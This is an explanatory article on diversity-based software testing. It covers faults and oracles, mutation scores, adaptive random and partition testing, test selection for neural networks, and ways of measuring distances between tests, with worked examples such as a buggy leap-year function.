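# Test-set diversity and fault detection in ordinary software and in neural networks

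## What is a fault, and what does it mean to call a test set diverse?

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether it behaves as it should. Almost any useful program accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so a tester picks some, called the test set, and hopes that they represent the rest. Testers have long held that the members of a test set should differ, since two nearly identical tests will probably expose or miss the same problem. Researchers call the techniques built on this idea diversity-based testing. Elgendy, Hierons and McMinn (2025), in *A systematic mapping study of the metrics, uses and subjects*, counted 167 papers on it, which used 79 measures of similarity in total. Some of the newer work applies the idea to neural networks, where "fault" needs a new definition.

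### Programs, oracles and faults

Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, divide a test into four parts: an input, the program under test, the output, and the oracle, which is whatever decides if the output is correct. Their running example is a function that should return true for leap years. A year is a leap year if it divides by 4, except that a year ending in 00 must also divide by 400. Suppose a programmer remembers only the first half of the rule:

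```
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

A leap-year function checks only whether `year % 4`, the remainder after division by 4, is zero. It returns true for 1900, which was not a leap year. That wrong output is a failure. The fault is the defect in the code that causes the failure, in this case the missing century rule. In *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020) explain in standard engineering terms that a developer makes a mistake, the mistake may introduce a fault, and the program may fail when a run encounters that fault.

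A program's input space is the set of all inputs it could receive. If the input space here is the years 1 to 2000, a single fault makes the function fail on fifteen of them (100, 200, 300, 500 and so on up to 1900). The failure rate, θ, is the share of the input space on which the program fails, which here is 15/2000, or 0.0075. A tester does not know θ beforehand. Under random testing, where inputs are drawn independently at random, twenty draws have a 14% chance of hitting at least one failing year (1 − 0.9925²⁰), and a hundred draws have a 53% chance. The failing years in this example are scattered, but in many programs failing inputs are next to each other in connected patches called failure regions. This is the usual reason for expecting spread-out tests to do better than random ones.

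The function could also have a second defect. If the programmer assumes two-digit years are typing errors and makes the function return false for every year below 100, it also fails on 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 96, another 24 years. A tester who tries ten of those years gets ten failures but finds only one fault, while a tester who tries only 96 and 1900 gets two failures and finds both faults. Repairing a fault removes all its failures at once, so the first tester will ship a program that still fails on 1900. Testers therefore count distinct faults rather than failures.

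Most of the work in testing is checking the results. Barr, Harman and colleagues note in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that most industrial testers have neither a formal specification nor an automatic check, and so must judge the system's behaviour by hand for every test. Simple partial checks exist, but they miss some faults. For example, Mughal and Bilal mention the condition that any year reported as a leap year must be divisible by 4. The buggy function wrongly reports 1900 as a leap year, but it passes this check because 1900 is divisible by 4. Only someone who knows the right answer for 1900 will catch the fault, and that person's time limits the number of tests. In *Test Set Diameter*, Feldt, Poulding and colleagues (2015) want small test sets made up of small tests, because a human will typically act as the oracle. The number of inputs a tester has time to label and check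 is the selection budget, and when that budget is only twenty inputs, the choice of inputs matters a good deal.

### Planted faults and code coverage

To find out whether one test set is better than another, a researcher needs programs with known faults. The easiest way to get them is to insert defects on purpose, called seeded faults. Feldt and colleagues used 32 variants of a small C program that searches for a pattern in text and replaces it, each with one fault inserted by hand. They counted a fault as found when the variant's output or exit status differed from the original program's, so they didn't need to build a separate oracle.

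Mutants are copies of a program with one small mechanical change each, such as `>` changed to `>=`, and a tool can generate thousands of them. A test kills a mutant when it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. The mutation score of a test set is the share of mutants it kills. Some mutants can't be killed because they behave the same as the original. For example, changing `year % 4 == 0` to `year % 4 <= 0` has no effect, because the remainder for a positive year is never negative. Researchers try to remove these equivalent mutants before calculating the score.

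Seeded faults can make a test set look better than it is if they are too easy to detect. In *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), the seeded faults supplied with a standard research collection had an average detection rate of 60%, and the researchers judged them too easy to separate good test sets from bad. They used mutants instead, and for three other programs, including the Linux kernel, they used real faults from earlier studies. The find-and-replace program that Feldt and colleagues tested comes from the same collection, so its seeded faults may also be too easy to detect.

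Researchers disagree somewhat about how well mutants stand in for real bugs. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) reviews earlier work that is mostly favourable. A 2014 study of Java projects found that mutation score correlated significantly with the detection of real faults, and a 2021 study at Google found that tests written to kill mutants also caught bugs in production systems. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, give a more conditional answer for tests written by language models. They had 11 models write 101,123 tests for 318 Java methods with documented real bugs. When the models worked from the corrected code, mutation score was a useful signal for comparing one model's tests with another's. When the models worked from code that already contained the bug, the researchers could not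 use mutation scores, because mutation testing discards any test that fails on the unaltered program, including the tests that expose the bug.

Code coverage, an older measure that takes less computation, is the percentage of a program's lines that the tests execute. In an example from *How is Testing Related to Single Statement Bugs?* (2024), tests that run 87 of 100 lines give 87% coverage. A stricter version, branch coverage, measures whether the tests have taken both paths at each yes-or-no decision in the code. *A Survey of the Metrics, Uses, and Subjects of Diversity-Based Techniques* (Elgendy, Hierons and McMinn, 2023) treats coverage as a form of diversity, since a test set must vary to reach every line. However, full coverage can still miss a fault. The original `is_leap_year` has one line of logic, so testing it with the single input 2023 gives full coverage, but the function returns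 the right answer for that year and the test finds no fault. The fault is a missing rule, and coverage measures only the code that is there.

### Rank correlation

Studies of diversity usually report a correlation between two scores, and most often they use Spearman's rank correlation coefficient, written ρ. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far two quantities put the same items in the same order. Take five test sets of ten tests each, with diversity scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, which find 1, 3, 2, 4 and 9 faults. Ranked by diversity they stand 1, 2, 3, 4, 5; ranked by faults they stand 1, 3, 2, 4, 5. When no values tie,

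ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. Two sets are out of place by one rank each, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Had the last set found 40 faults instead of 9, ρ would be the same. Feldt and colleagues chose the measure because they had no reason to think that their scores followed a bell curve, and Spearman's method does not need them to.

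A common scale treats a correlation coefficient below 0.4 as weak, 0.4 to 0.7 as moderate, 0.7 to 0.9 as strong, and anything higher as extremely strong. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) applies this scale to neural networks. A correlation is statistically significant if one that large would seldom turn up by chance when there is no real correlation, so with enough data even a tiny correlation is significant. For example, Zhao and colleagues found a statistically significant coefficient of 0.031 (of the ordinary kind, computed on raw values) between the number of tests in a suite and its mutation score, which is too small to matter in practice.

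Test-set size can also confound comparisons, because a larger set usually covers more code and finds more faults. Coverage and faults found can therefore rise together only because both increase with size. Earlier work that Zhao and colleagues set out to replicate found that, for human-written tests, the correlation between coverage and effectiveness largely vanished among suites of equal size. Zhao and colleagues did not find size to be much of a confounder for machine-written tests, but controlling for it takes little effort, and a fair test of diversity compares sets of the same size.

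### A neural network as the thing under test

A neural network that classifies handwritten digits takes the brightness of every pixel in an image, passes those numbers through layers of simple arithmetic, and outputs a probability for each of the ten digits. Its answer is the digit with the highest probability. The arithmetic depends on many numbers called weights. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets these weights by adjusting them over thousands of labelled inputs (images paired with the right answer) until the network's answers mostly agree with the labels. The network can therefore give wrong answers even when no line of the code that does the arithmetic is faulty.

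A neural network fails when it mispredicts, meaning that it gives a wrong answer on a labelled input. Mispredictions are often plentiful. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) ran a small network called LeNet-5 on the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. It got 1,215 wrong, a failure rate of about 12%, which is some sixteen times that of the leap-year function with only its first fault. At such rates any tester will find failures, but it is hard to tell how many separate causes they have. One crude method is to sort mispredictions by label pair, so that every 7 classified as a 1 belongs to one type. Ten digits give 10 × 9 = 90 possible types, which *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) uses as its maximum. Aghababaeyan and colleagues instead group similar mispredicted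 images into clusters and count each cluster as one fault.

Paying people to label a million photographs costs much more than running a network on them. The label is the oracle here, so a tester with a small budget wants to choose images before anyone has labelled them. The tester has two sources of information at that point.

The first is the network's own output. A network might give one image 0.99 for a single digit, and another image 0.40 for one digit and 0.38 for a second. An uncertainty score reduces each output to a single number, which is high when no answer clearly leads.

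The second is the image itself. Comparing pixels directly works poorly, because shifting a picture slightly changes most of its pixels but not its content. Researchers therefore pass each image through another network, already trained on a large general collection, and use the numbers from one of its later layers as the image's feature vector. Aghababaeyan and colleagues took 512 numbers per image from VGG-16, a network trained on more than 14 million labelled photographs. Images with similar shapes and colours should get similar vectors. Since the vectors come from a different network, the tester doesn't need to see inside the network under test or even run it.

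### The two claims

A test set is diverse only relative to some measure of difference between its members. The years 100, 500 and 900 are far apart as numbers, but each leaves a remainder of 100 when divided by 400, so the leap-year rule treats them as the same case. A measure that compared remainders would count them as duplicates. Diversity is also a property of the whole set, whereas an uncertainty score belongs to a single input. An image can be worth testing on its own and still add nothing to a set that already contains five like it.

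For a given diversity measure, the diversity hypothesis can mean two things. The correlation claim is that among test sets of equal size, however they were produced, the more diverse ones tend to reveal more distinct faults. The selection claim is that choosing tests to maximise diversity reveals more distinct faults than choosing them by some other method, and it is incomplete until that method is specified.

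The correlation claim can hold when the selection claim fails. Suppose a large pool of images falls into six equally large groups. The network gets every image wrong in three of the groups, for a different reason in each, so each of these groups is one fault. It gets every image right in the other three. A tester can label only three images and measures diversity by the number of groups represented. Sets drawn from one group reveal half a fault on average, sets from two groups reveal one, and sets from three groups reveal 1.5, so the correlation claim holds. Three images drawn at random from the whole pool reveal 1.26 faults on average, so picking for diversity beats random testing. But suppose the network's probabilities are spread out on exactly the images in the three bad groups. A tester who draws three of those uncertain images at random will find 2.11 faults on average, so the selection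 claim fails when diversity is compared with uncertainty. If the highest uncertainty scores instead all fall in one bad group, a tester who takes the top three images finds only one fault, fewer than the 1.5 expected from picking for diversity. Only experiments can show which situation a real network resembles.

Choosing the most diverse test set can find fewer faults than choosing at random. Suppose the pool gains three odd but legible digits, one tiny, one tilted and one in thick marker, and the network classifies them all correctly. If the diversity score now measures distance between feature vectors, these three may well form the most diverse set in the pool, yet they reveal no faults. Random sets will rarely contain them, so the correlation between diversity and fault detection over random sets barely changes. That correlation describes ordinary test sets, whereas a procedure that maximises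 diversity picks extreme ones. For a related reason, Feldt and colleagues sampled in bands to cover a wider range of diversity scores, since random subsets would mostly have had middling ones.

Their study also treats the questions separately. They first asked whether more diverse sets had higher code coverage, then whether sets picked for diversity beat random ones on coverage and seeded faults. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested the correlation claim for networks and state that they did not investigate selection. Other researchers study only selection. For example, *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) compares 15 selection methods.

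A selection method can be useful even if its score correlates only weakly with fault detection. According to *Identifying and Replicating Code Patterns Driving Performance Regressions in Software Systems* (2025), Papadakis and colleagues found that mutation score correlated only weakly with the detection of real faults in C and Java programs, but that raising the score still improved detection significantly.

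## Why would spreading tests apart find faults in a program?

The usual argument for spreading tests apart relies on failure regions. If a program has them, inputs near a failing input will mostly fail too, and inputs near a passing input will mostly pass. A tester therefore learns little from running inputs near one that passed, and an input far from every passed test is a better choice for the next test. Huang and colleagues give this reasoning as the motive for adaptive random testing, a family of methods that draw tests at random but use a rule to keep them apart.

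Suppose a program takes one number between 0 and 1 and fails on a single interval of length 0.01 at an unknown position. A random test has a 1% chance of failing. If one test has passed and the tester places a second 0.001 away, the second can fail only if one end of the failing interval lies between them, which has a chance of about 0.1%. At a distance of 0.005 the chance is about 0.5%, and at 0.01 it reaches 1%. Moving the tests further apart than that does not raise the chance, because no interval of length 0.01 can contain both. So tests need to be far enough apart, but not as far apart as possible, and how far is enough depends on the size of a failing region the tester has not found yet.

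The argument may not hold, for two reasons. First, failing inputs may not be neighbours. A leap-year function without the century rule fails on 1900 but passes on 1899 and 1901, so a tester can infer nothing about one year from a pass on the year before. Second, failing inputs may form regions so small that almost any two tests are already too far apart to fall in the same one, so spreading them further changes very little.

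### Where failing inputs lie

The evidence that failing inputs form connected regions comes mostly from numerical programs. *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2009) traces it back to White and Cohen, who in 1980 analysed mistakes in the conditions where a program chooses between two paths. A mistaken condition sends some inputs down the wrong path, and these inputs usually lie side by side. In 1988 Ammann and Knight mapped the failures of a few programs that decide whether to launch a missile, and described the failing regions as "locally continuous". In 1993 Bishop studied control programs for nuclear reactors and found that almost every fault produced one connected patch of failing inputs, which he called a blob.

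Chen, Ackah-Arthur and colleagues (2019) describe two more studies in *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing*. In extensive experiments on how software fails, Finelli saw errors whenever the inputs came from certain connected regions. Van der Meulen and colleagues collected a large number of faulty programs by different authors in several languages and found that failing inputs often clustered. Their collection is the broadest, whereas Ammann and Knight had a small sample and could see the regions only at the resolution of their scan. In a 2009 review, Chen and colleagues limit the general conclusion that failing inputs cluster to numerical programs, where it is clear which inputs are next to each other.

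In 1996 Chan and colleagues sorted failing inputs into three shapes. A block is a compact patch, a strip is long and thin, and a point pattern consists of single inputs or tiny patches scattered over the whole input space. The 2019 review illustrates each shape with a short program that takes two numbers, X and Y. The block program should output 2X when both numbers are between 0 and 10, but it outputs X, so it fails throughout that square. The strip program compares Y with 0 instead of 1, so inputs with Y between 0 and 1 take the wrong branch whatever X is. These inputs form a band across the input space. When X and Y are both divisible by 4, the point program subtracts instead of adding, so its failing inputs form a grid of isolated points. The fifteen years on which the leap-year function fails also form a point pattern, along a line.

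Chan and colleagues argued that blocks and strips are much more common than points. The examples suggest that the balance could differ between kinds of software, because the shape depends on the condition that guards the faulty line. The ordinary slip of writing a minus sign for a plus sign would have produced a block if the faulty line had run for all X and Y between 0 and 10. Programs with many thresholds will tend to have blocks and strips, while programs that depend on remainders, flags or exact matches will have more points.

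### Adaptive random testing

Chen, Leung and Mak (2004), in *Adaptive Random Testing*, describe the original method, which they call the fixed-size candidate set. It works as follows:

1. Draw one input at random and run it.
2. If it passes, draw k new inputs at random. These are the candidates.
3. For each candidate, measure the distance to the nearest test already run.
4. Run the candidate for which this distance is largest, and discard the others.
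5. Go back to step 2, and stop when a test fails or the budget runs out.

For numeric inputs, the distance is the straight-line distance. If the executed tests are t₁, …, tₙ, the method picks the candidate c with the largest minᵢ dist(c, tᵢ), which is the distance from c to the nearest executed test.

Their example is a program with two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 10. It checks x + y > 3 where it should check x + y > 4, so it fails when the sum is above 3 and at most 4. Suppose a tester has run (2.2, 2.2) and (8, 7), and both passed. The next three candidates are (2.1, 2.1), (0.5, 3) and (7, 3). Their nearest executed tests are 0.14, 1.88 and 4.12 away, so the method runs (7, 3), which passes. Of the two rejected candidates, (2.1, 2.1) would also have passed, but (0.5, 3), whose sum is 3.5, would have failed. Choosing by distance improves the odds of finding a fault over many choices,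 but any single choice can miss one.

Chen, Leung and Mak tried values of k from 2 to 100 on their programs. They found the first failure sooner with larger values, but saw little further improvement beyond 10, so they settled on k = 10. Selecting n tests takes on the order of kn² distance calculations, which can matter when the tests run quickly.

They judged the method by its F-measure, the expected number of tests run until the first failure. For random testing with replacement (where the same input can come up twice), the F-measure is 1/θ. The missing century rule has a θ of 0.0075, so a tester who draws years at random needs about 133 of them on average to catch it. The F-measure suits ordinary testing because testers usually stop at the first failure and repair the fault before continuing. But it doesn't measure how many distinct faults a fixed number of tests would reveal.

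The 2004 experiment used twelve published numerical programs of 30 to 200 statements, each with three to nine seeded errors and a failure rate between 0.0003 and 0.0018. The researchers ran random testing and adaptive random testing 3,000 times each on every program, giving both the same random first test. Adaptive random testing cut the F-measure by 34% to 52% on nine programs. On el2, for example, it needed 686 tests on average, against 1,431 for random testing. On the other three programs the savings were 11%, 1.7% and 1.2%, and the last two were within the margin of error. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, had reported the same split of nine and three from an earlier run. They explained that the failures in the three exceptions form point patterns, for which spreading tests apart should not help.

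Simulations separate the patterns more cleanly, because the researcher chooses the shape and size of the failing region and places it at random. Chen and Huang (2004), in *Adaptive Random Testing by Localization*, list F-measures for a failure rate of 0.001, where random testing needs 1,000 tests. The figures for the two methods below come from an earlier paper by Chan and colleagues. Restricted random testing, the second method, draws a circle around every executed test and runs the first random input outside all the circles.

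| Failure pattern | Random testing | Fixed-size candidate set | Restricted random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 1,000 | 633 | 621 |
| Strip | 1,000 | 782 | 710 |
| Point | 1,000 | 927 | 953 |

The saving is 37% or 38% for a block, 22% to 29% for a strip and 5% to 7% for points. In a unit square input space, a square block of area 0.001 has sides of about 0.03, while a strip of length 1 with the same area is 0.001 wide. Two tests 0.01 apart can easily fall in the same block but will seldom fall in the same strip, so spreading tests apart saves less when the region is thin. Chen and Huang simulated the point pattern as ten small circles. If Chan and colleagues did something similar, their points were small connected regions, which would explain why the saving on points is small but not zero.

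### The most that spacing can save

Many variants of adaptive random testing have appeared since, and the best need about half as many tests as random testing. A program with a single numeric input shows why they can't do much better. Suppose again that the input ranges from 0 to 1 and the program fails on one interval of length θ = 0.01 at an unknown place. Random testing needs 1/0.01 = 100 tests on average to find a failure.

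If we place 99 tests at 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on up to 0.99, the failing interval contains exactly one of them, wherever it starts between 0 and 0.99. If every starting place is equally likely, then whatever order we run the tests in, the one that fails is equally likely to be the first, the second or any other up to the ninety-ninth. Finding the failure therefore takes (1 + 99)/2 = 50 tests on average.

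No other set of tests can do better than the evenly spaced ones. A test catches the interval only if the interval starts within the 0.01 just before the test, so one test covers at most 1/99 of the possible starting places. After n tests, the chance of having found the fault is therefore at most n/99, and the evenly spaced tests reach that limit for every n. Random testing is slower because some tests land within 0.01 of earlier ones and cover some of the same starting places again. After 99 random tests, there is still a 37% chance (0.99⁹⁹) that none has found the fault.

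This waste builds up slowly. Ten random tests have a 9.6% chance of finding the fault, and ten evenly spaced tests have a 10.1% chance. With fifty tests, the chances are 39.5% and 50.5%. Spacing helps much only when there are enough tests that random ones would often land within a failing region's width of each other, so a tester running ten tests would hardly notice the difference here.

Chen and Merkel (2008), in *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness*, proved that the factor of two holds much more generally. They imagined a tester with more information than any real one, who knows that the failing inputs form one connected region and knows its size, shape and orientation, but treats every location as equally likely. This tester's best strategy is to run a regular grid of tests in any order, and its F-measure is at least half that of random testing with replacement. The result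 also holds for several connected regions. Adaptive random testing ignores the size and shape of the failing region, yet it often comes close to this limit. Chen and colleagues conclude that any further improvement would have to come from information about where the failures are.

The 52% saving on el2 is slightly above the limit, but each average in that experiment had a margin of error of up to 5%, which is enough to account for the difference. The limit is also an average over all possible locations of the failing region. In any one program that region is fixed, and its location can happen to suit the method.

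### Two tests and their overlap

The same reasoning applies to any two tests, whatever the shape of the failing region. Let p₁ be the chance that the first test fails and p₂ the chance that the second does. Then

P(at least one fails) = p₁ + p₂ − P(both fail).

Suppose we run two tests, and each fails with probability 0.1. The chance of seeing a failure is the sum of these probabilities minus the probability that both tests fail. If the tests are identical, both fail whenever one does, so the chance is 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.10. If they fail independently, both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the chance is 0.19. If they are so far apart that no failing region could contain both, the chance is 0.20. Distances in between give intermediate results. For example, if the failing region is an interval of length 0.1 and the tests are 0.05 apart, half of the possible intervals that contain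 one test also contain the other, so the chance is 0.15.

Spreading the tests apart lowers the overlap but does not change p₁ or p₂. The expected number of failures, p₁ + p₂, is 0.20 in all three cases, so spread-out tests produce as many failures on average as identical ones, but fewer repeats.

The identity also shows that separating tests completely gains little over choosing them independently at random, which already removes most of the overlap. Separation adds only 0.01 to the chance of seeing a failure at this failure rate, and would add one in a million at θ = 0.001. Raising p₁ and p₂ can help far more. If a tester has reason to suspect a part of the program where a test has a 0.3 chance of failing, even two identical tests there have a 0.30 chance of revealing a failure, compared with 0.20 for two perfectly separated tests elsewhere.

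When a program has several faults, two failing tests may have failed for different reasons. If each failure comes from a single fault, the identity becomes

expected distinct faults found = p₁ + p₂ − P(both fail because of the same fault).

Two tests that always fail together are both useful if each exposes a different fault. Suppose two faults each cause failures on 5% of the inputs, in separate regions. On average, two identical tests find 0.10 faults, two independent tests find 0.195, and two tests too far apart to hit the same region find 0.20.

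The difference grows with the number of tests. Suppose a program has ten faults, each with its own failing interval of length 0.01. A hundred random tests find 6.3 of them on average, since each fault has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of being missed. The 99 evenly spaced tests find all ten. But this example favors even spacing because the failing intervals are all the same size. Suppose instead that there are two faults, a large one with a failing interval of length 0.05 and a tiny one with an interval of length 0.0001. The evenly spaced tests then hit the large fault about five times and have only a 1% chance of hitting the tiny one, which is no better than random testing. To avoid those repeats, a tester would need a measure of distance that treats all the inputs in the large interval as nearly the same test.

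### Different inputs run different code

A second explanation is that varied tests can run more of the program's code. Two inputs that follow the same path run the same lines, so the second adds little, but an input that takes another path can reach a faulty line that the others missed.

The two explanations fit together. A program's conditions divide its inputs into groups that follow the same path. When those conditions are simple thresholds, each group is a connected region, so the distance between two inputs roughly indicates whether they run the same code. Ordinary distance is misleading when the conditions test for remainders, as in the leap-year rule. In their 2009 review, Chen and colleagues say a distance measure for testing should estimate how likely two inputs are to fail or pass together, and they expect inputs that trigger similar computations to do so.

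They give an example of a measure built on this idea. An object-recognition system's behaviour depends only on an object's shape, its base colour and whether it is larger than one cubic metre. The distance between two inputs is the number of these properties that differ. A small light-red cube and a small deep-red cube are at distance 0, since the shade doesn't matter, and a large blue cube is at distance 2 from either. Unlike a simple numeric distance, this measure requires the tester to work out from the specification which properties matter.

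Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2013), in *Code Coverage of Adaptive Random Testing*, used this kind of measure on ten UNIX utilities of 90 to 842 lines. They compared random tests with tests from the fixed-size candidate set, in sets of 1 to 1,000, and measured how much of the code each set ran and how many mutants it killed. Spread-out tests generally covered more code and killed more mutants when the sets were small. Random testing caught up with larger sets, because most of the code that could run had already been covered. The one exception was a program that compares two sorted files, where random tests did marginally better on one of the four coverage measures when the sets were small.

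The mutant results deserve some caution. The researchers treated a mutant as equivalent to the original program if 100,000 random tests failed to kill it, and left it out of the score. For the sorting program, this removed 1,315 of 1,388 mutants. Some of those may have been real faults that were very hard to detect, so the scores describe the easier faults. The researchers also chose the properties for the distance measure themselves, and for some programs they had to read the source code to do it. That makes it hard to tell how much of the gain came from spreading the tests and how much from knowing which properties to spread them over.

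### Partition testing

Long before adaptive random testing appeared, testers spread their tests by partition testing, in which they divide the input space into parts and run at least one test from each. The parts may be based on the features in the specification, the paths through the code or the errors a programmer worries about. If the inputs in each part either all passed or all failed, one test per part would expose every failure region.

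In 1984 Duran and Ntafos compared partition testing with random testing in simulations and found little difference when both used the same number of tests. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, varied the assumptions to see if the result would hold. They compared the chance that n random tests reveal a failure, 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ, with the chance that partition testing does, 1 − ∏(1 − θᵢ)ⁿⁱ, where θ is the overall failure rate, θᵢ is the failure rate in part i and nᵢ is the number of tests run there.

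In their simplest model, the parts are equally large, each gets one test, and all the failures are in a single part, which is the best case for partition testing. At a failure rate θ of 0.01, random testing was 96% as likely as partition testing to find a failure when there were ten parts, and 79% as likely when there were fifty. The ratio never falls below 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, and it gets that low only when the number of parts is close to 1/θ. The 99 evenly spaced tests on the line are an example of this, since they always find the fault, while 99 random tests find it 63% of the time.

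Hamlet and Taylor also varied the model of Duran and Ntafos, in which the parts differ in size and a few of them fail almost everywhere. Random testing remained at least 80% as effective as partition testing. In Duran and Ntafos's original case, 32 random tests did as well as 25 tests spread over 25 parts. Making each part more uniform internally helped partition testing only slightly. When Hamlet and Taylor made the failure-prone parts smaller, the relative effectiveness of random testing dropped from 0.90 to 0.77, because random tests seldom landed in those parts while partition testing still gave each one a test. They concluded that partition testing gains its advantage only by sampling more heavily where failures can occur.

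The two-test identity explains this result. Placing one test in each part reduces the overlap between tests, which is already small, whereas choosing parts where failures are likely raises the chance that each test fails. Suppose a program fails on 1% of its inputs, and all the failing inputs lie in one of ten equal parts, where one input in ten fails. Ten random tests find a failure 9.6% of the time, and one test in each part finds one 10% of the time. A tester who suspects the right part and runs all ten tests there finds a failure 65% of the time, but one who suspects the wrong part and runs them all there never does.

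Hamlet and Taylor proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates tests on the routines most likely to be faulty, such as those written by the least experienced programmer on the project, those that have failed before, and those that changed late in the design. The distance between two inputs contains no information of this kind.

A tester with no such clues can still avoid doing worse than random testing. A 2001 paper by Chen and colleagues describes a proof that if each part gets tests in proportion to its size, the chance of finding a failure is never lower than with random testing, wherever the failing inputs are. No other way of allocating tests guarantees this. In one experiment with seeded errors, researchers divided the input space into as many equal parts as there were tests and ran one test in each. The improvement over random testing averaged about 7.5% and reached 27% on one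 program.

The guarantee does not cover the fixed-size candidate set method, because it doesn't sample the input space evenly. Chen, Kuo and Liu (2008) found in *Distributing Test Cases More Evenly in Adaptive Random Testing* that keeping tests far apart pushes them towards the edges of the input space, and that this effect is stronger for programs with more inputs. A small failing region in the middle can then take longer to find than with random testing.

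## How is the diversity of a test set measured?

To measure the diversity of a test set, a tester first chooses which part of each test to compare, such as its input, its output or its path through the code. Two tests may match in one of these and differ in another. *Visualizing test diversity to support test optimisation* (2018), a study of manual testing, treats this choice as the first step of any diversity-based method.

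### What to compare

*Enhancing and Evaluating Software Test Case Diversity* (Elgendy, 2025) sorts the 167 papers from the 2025 mapping study by what they compare. The largest group, 34 papers, compares inputs. Another 32 compare test scripts, the short programs that set up an input, run the code and check the result. Nine compare outputs, nine compare the paths a program takes as it runs, and nine compare the code that the tests cover. Others compare requirements, screens or running times.

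Whether to compare tests by their inputs, outputs or paths through the program depends partly on what the tester already has. Feldt and colleagues concentrated on inputs because these can exist before anyone has written the program. Comparing outputs or paths requires running every candidate test first. Researchers who compare outputs reason that two tests with different kinds of output have probably followed different paths.

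The leap-year function without the century rule shows how much the choice of measure can matter. It returns true for both 1900 and 1904, and it has only one line of logic, so both years follow the same path. A diversity measure based on outputs or paths therefore counts them as the same test, even though the function is wrong about 1900 and right about 1904.

### Distances between two tests

For inputs that are lists of numbers, the usual measure is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance that adaptive random testing also uses:

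d(x, y) = √((x₁ − y₁)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²).

The distance between two tests depends on the units of their inputs. Suppose a program takes a price between 0 and 10,000 and a discount rate between 0 and 1. Two tests that differ only by 100 in price are 100 apart, while two that differ only in discount rate are at most 1 apart. Price will determine nearly every comparison of distances unless the tester rescales both inputs to the same range.

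For strings, Hamming distance is the number of positions at which the characters differ. It needs strings of equal length, so Elgendy pads the shorter one with blank characters. Edit distance, also known as Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. The two distances can be very different. For example, "abcde" and "xabcde" have an edit distance of 1 but a Hamming distance of 6 after padding, because the extra letter at the front shifts every other letter by one position.

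Jaccard distance compares sets. For two sets A and B it is

1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

that is, one minus the share of all their elements that they have in common. If one test uses a program's login, search and print features and another uses login, search and export, they share two features out of four, and their distance is 0.5.

In Elgendy's count, Euclidean distance appears in 35 papers, edit distance and Jaccard distance in 31 each, and Hamming distance in 19. The choice mostly depends on the kind of data, and no distance stands out as the best. One study in the count found edit distance the most effective for string inputs, while another, which compared the text of test scripts, favored Manhattan distance (the sum of the absolute differences).

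### From pairs to a whole set

Twenty tests have 190 pairwise distances, so comparing the diversity of two sets requires a single number for each set. Feldt and colleagues describe two common approaches. In adaptive random testing, the goal is to keep the smallest distance in the set large. Bueno and colleagues add up the distance from each test to its nearest neighbour and look for the set with the largest sum. A simpler measure is the sum of the distances between all pairs, though some researchers use the average.

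The scores need not agree. Take a program whose input is one number between 0 and 100, and three sets of four tests each:

| Tests | Smallest distance | Sum of nearest-neighbour distances | Sum over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 24, 48, 72 | 24 | 96 | 240 |
| 0, 20, 60, 100 | 20 | 120 | 340 |
| 0, 1, 99, 100 | 1 | 4 | 398 |

Each score ranks a different set highest. If the program fails on an interval of length 20 at an unknown place, the set with the largest minimum distance has a 75% chance of finding the fault, compared with 50% for the set with the largest nearest-neighbour sum and 2.5% for the set with the largest sum of distances over all pairs. The last set consists of two tight groups at opposite ends of the range, and the long distances between the groups make up for the tiny ones within them.

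After choosing a diversity score, a tester still has to find the set that maximises it. There are more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 tests from a pool of 1,000, so researchers build the set step by step. Elgendy, Hierons and McMinn (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating the Use of Bytecode for Diversity-Based Test Case Prioritisation*, describe a method by Ledru and colleagues that begins with the test whose nearest neighbour is furthest away, then repeatedly adds the test furthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen. The fixed-size candidate set method is similar but considers only a few random candidates at each step instead of the whole pool. In his thesis, Elgendy also tried starting with the whole pool and repeatedly removing one test at random from the closest pair until the pool reached the size he wanted. Ledru's method and Elgendy's both need the distance between every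 two tests, which takes 499,500 calculations for a pool of 1,000.

### Compression and test set diameter

Every distance so far suits one kind of data. Feldt and colleagues wanted a measure that would work on numbers, text, images and execution traces alike, and they took it from information theory. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A million repetitions of "ab" have a low complexity, because a very short program can print them, while a random string has no description much shorter than itself. K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it receives y as its input. The information distance between two strings is

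ID(x, y) = max{K(x|y), K(y|x)},

the length of the shortest program that turns one into the other, in whichever direction is harder. If any other reasonable measure finds a similarity between two strings, information distance will reflect it too. Long strings tend to be further apart than short ones simply because they contain more information, so researchers divide by max{K(x), K(y)}, which gives a number between 0 and 1.

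No general method can find the shortest program for a string. Compression software offers a substitute, because a file compresses well when it has a short description. Write C(x) for the size of x after compression and xy for the two strings joined together, and let x be the string that compresses to the smaller size. The normalised compression distance, or NCD, is then

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − C(x)) / C(y).

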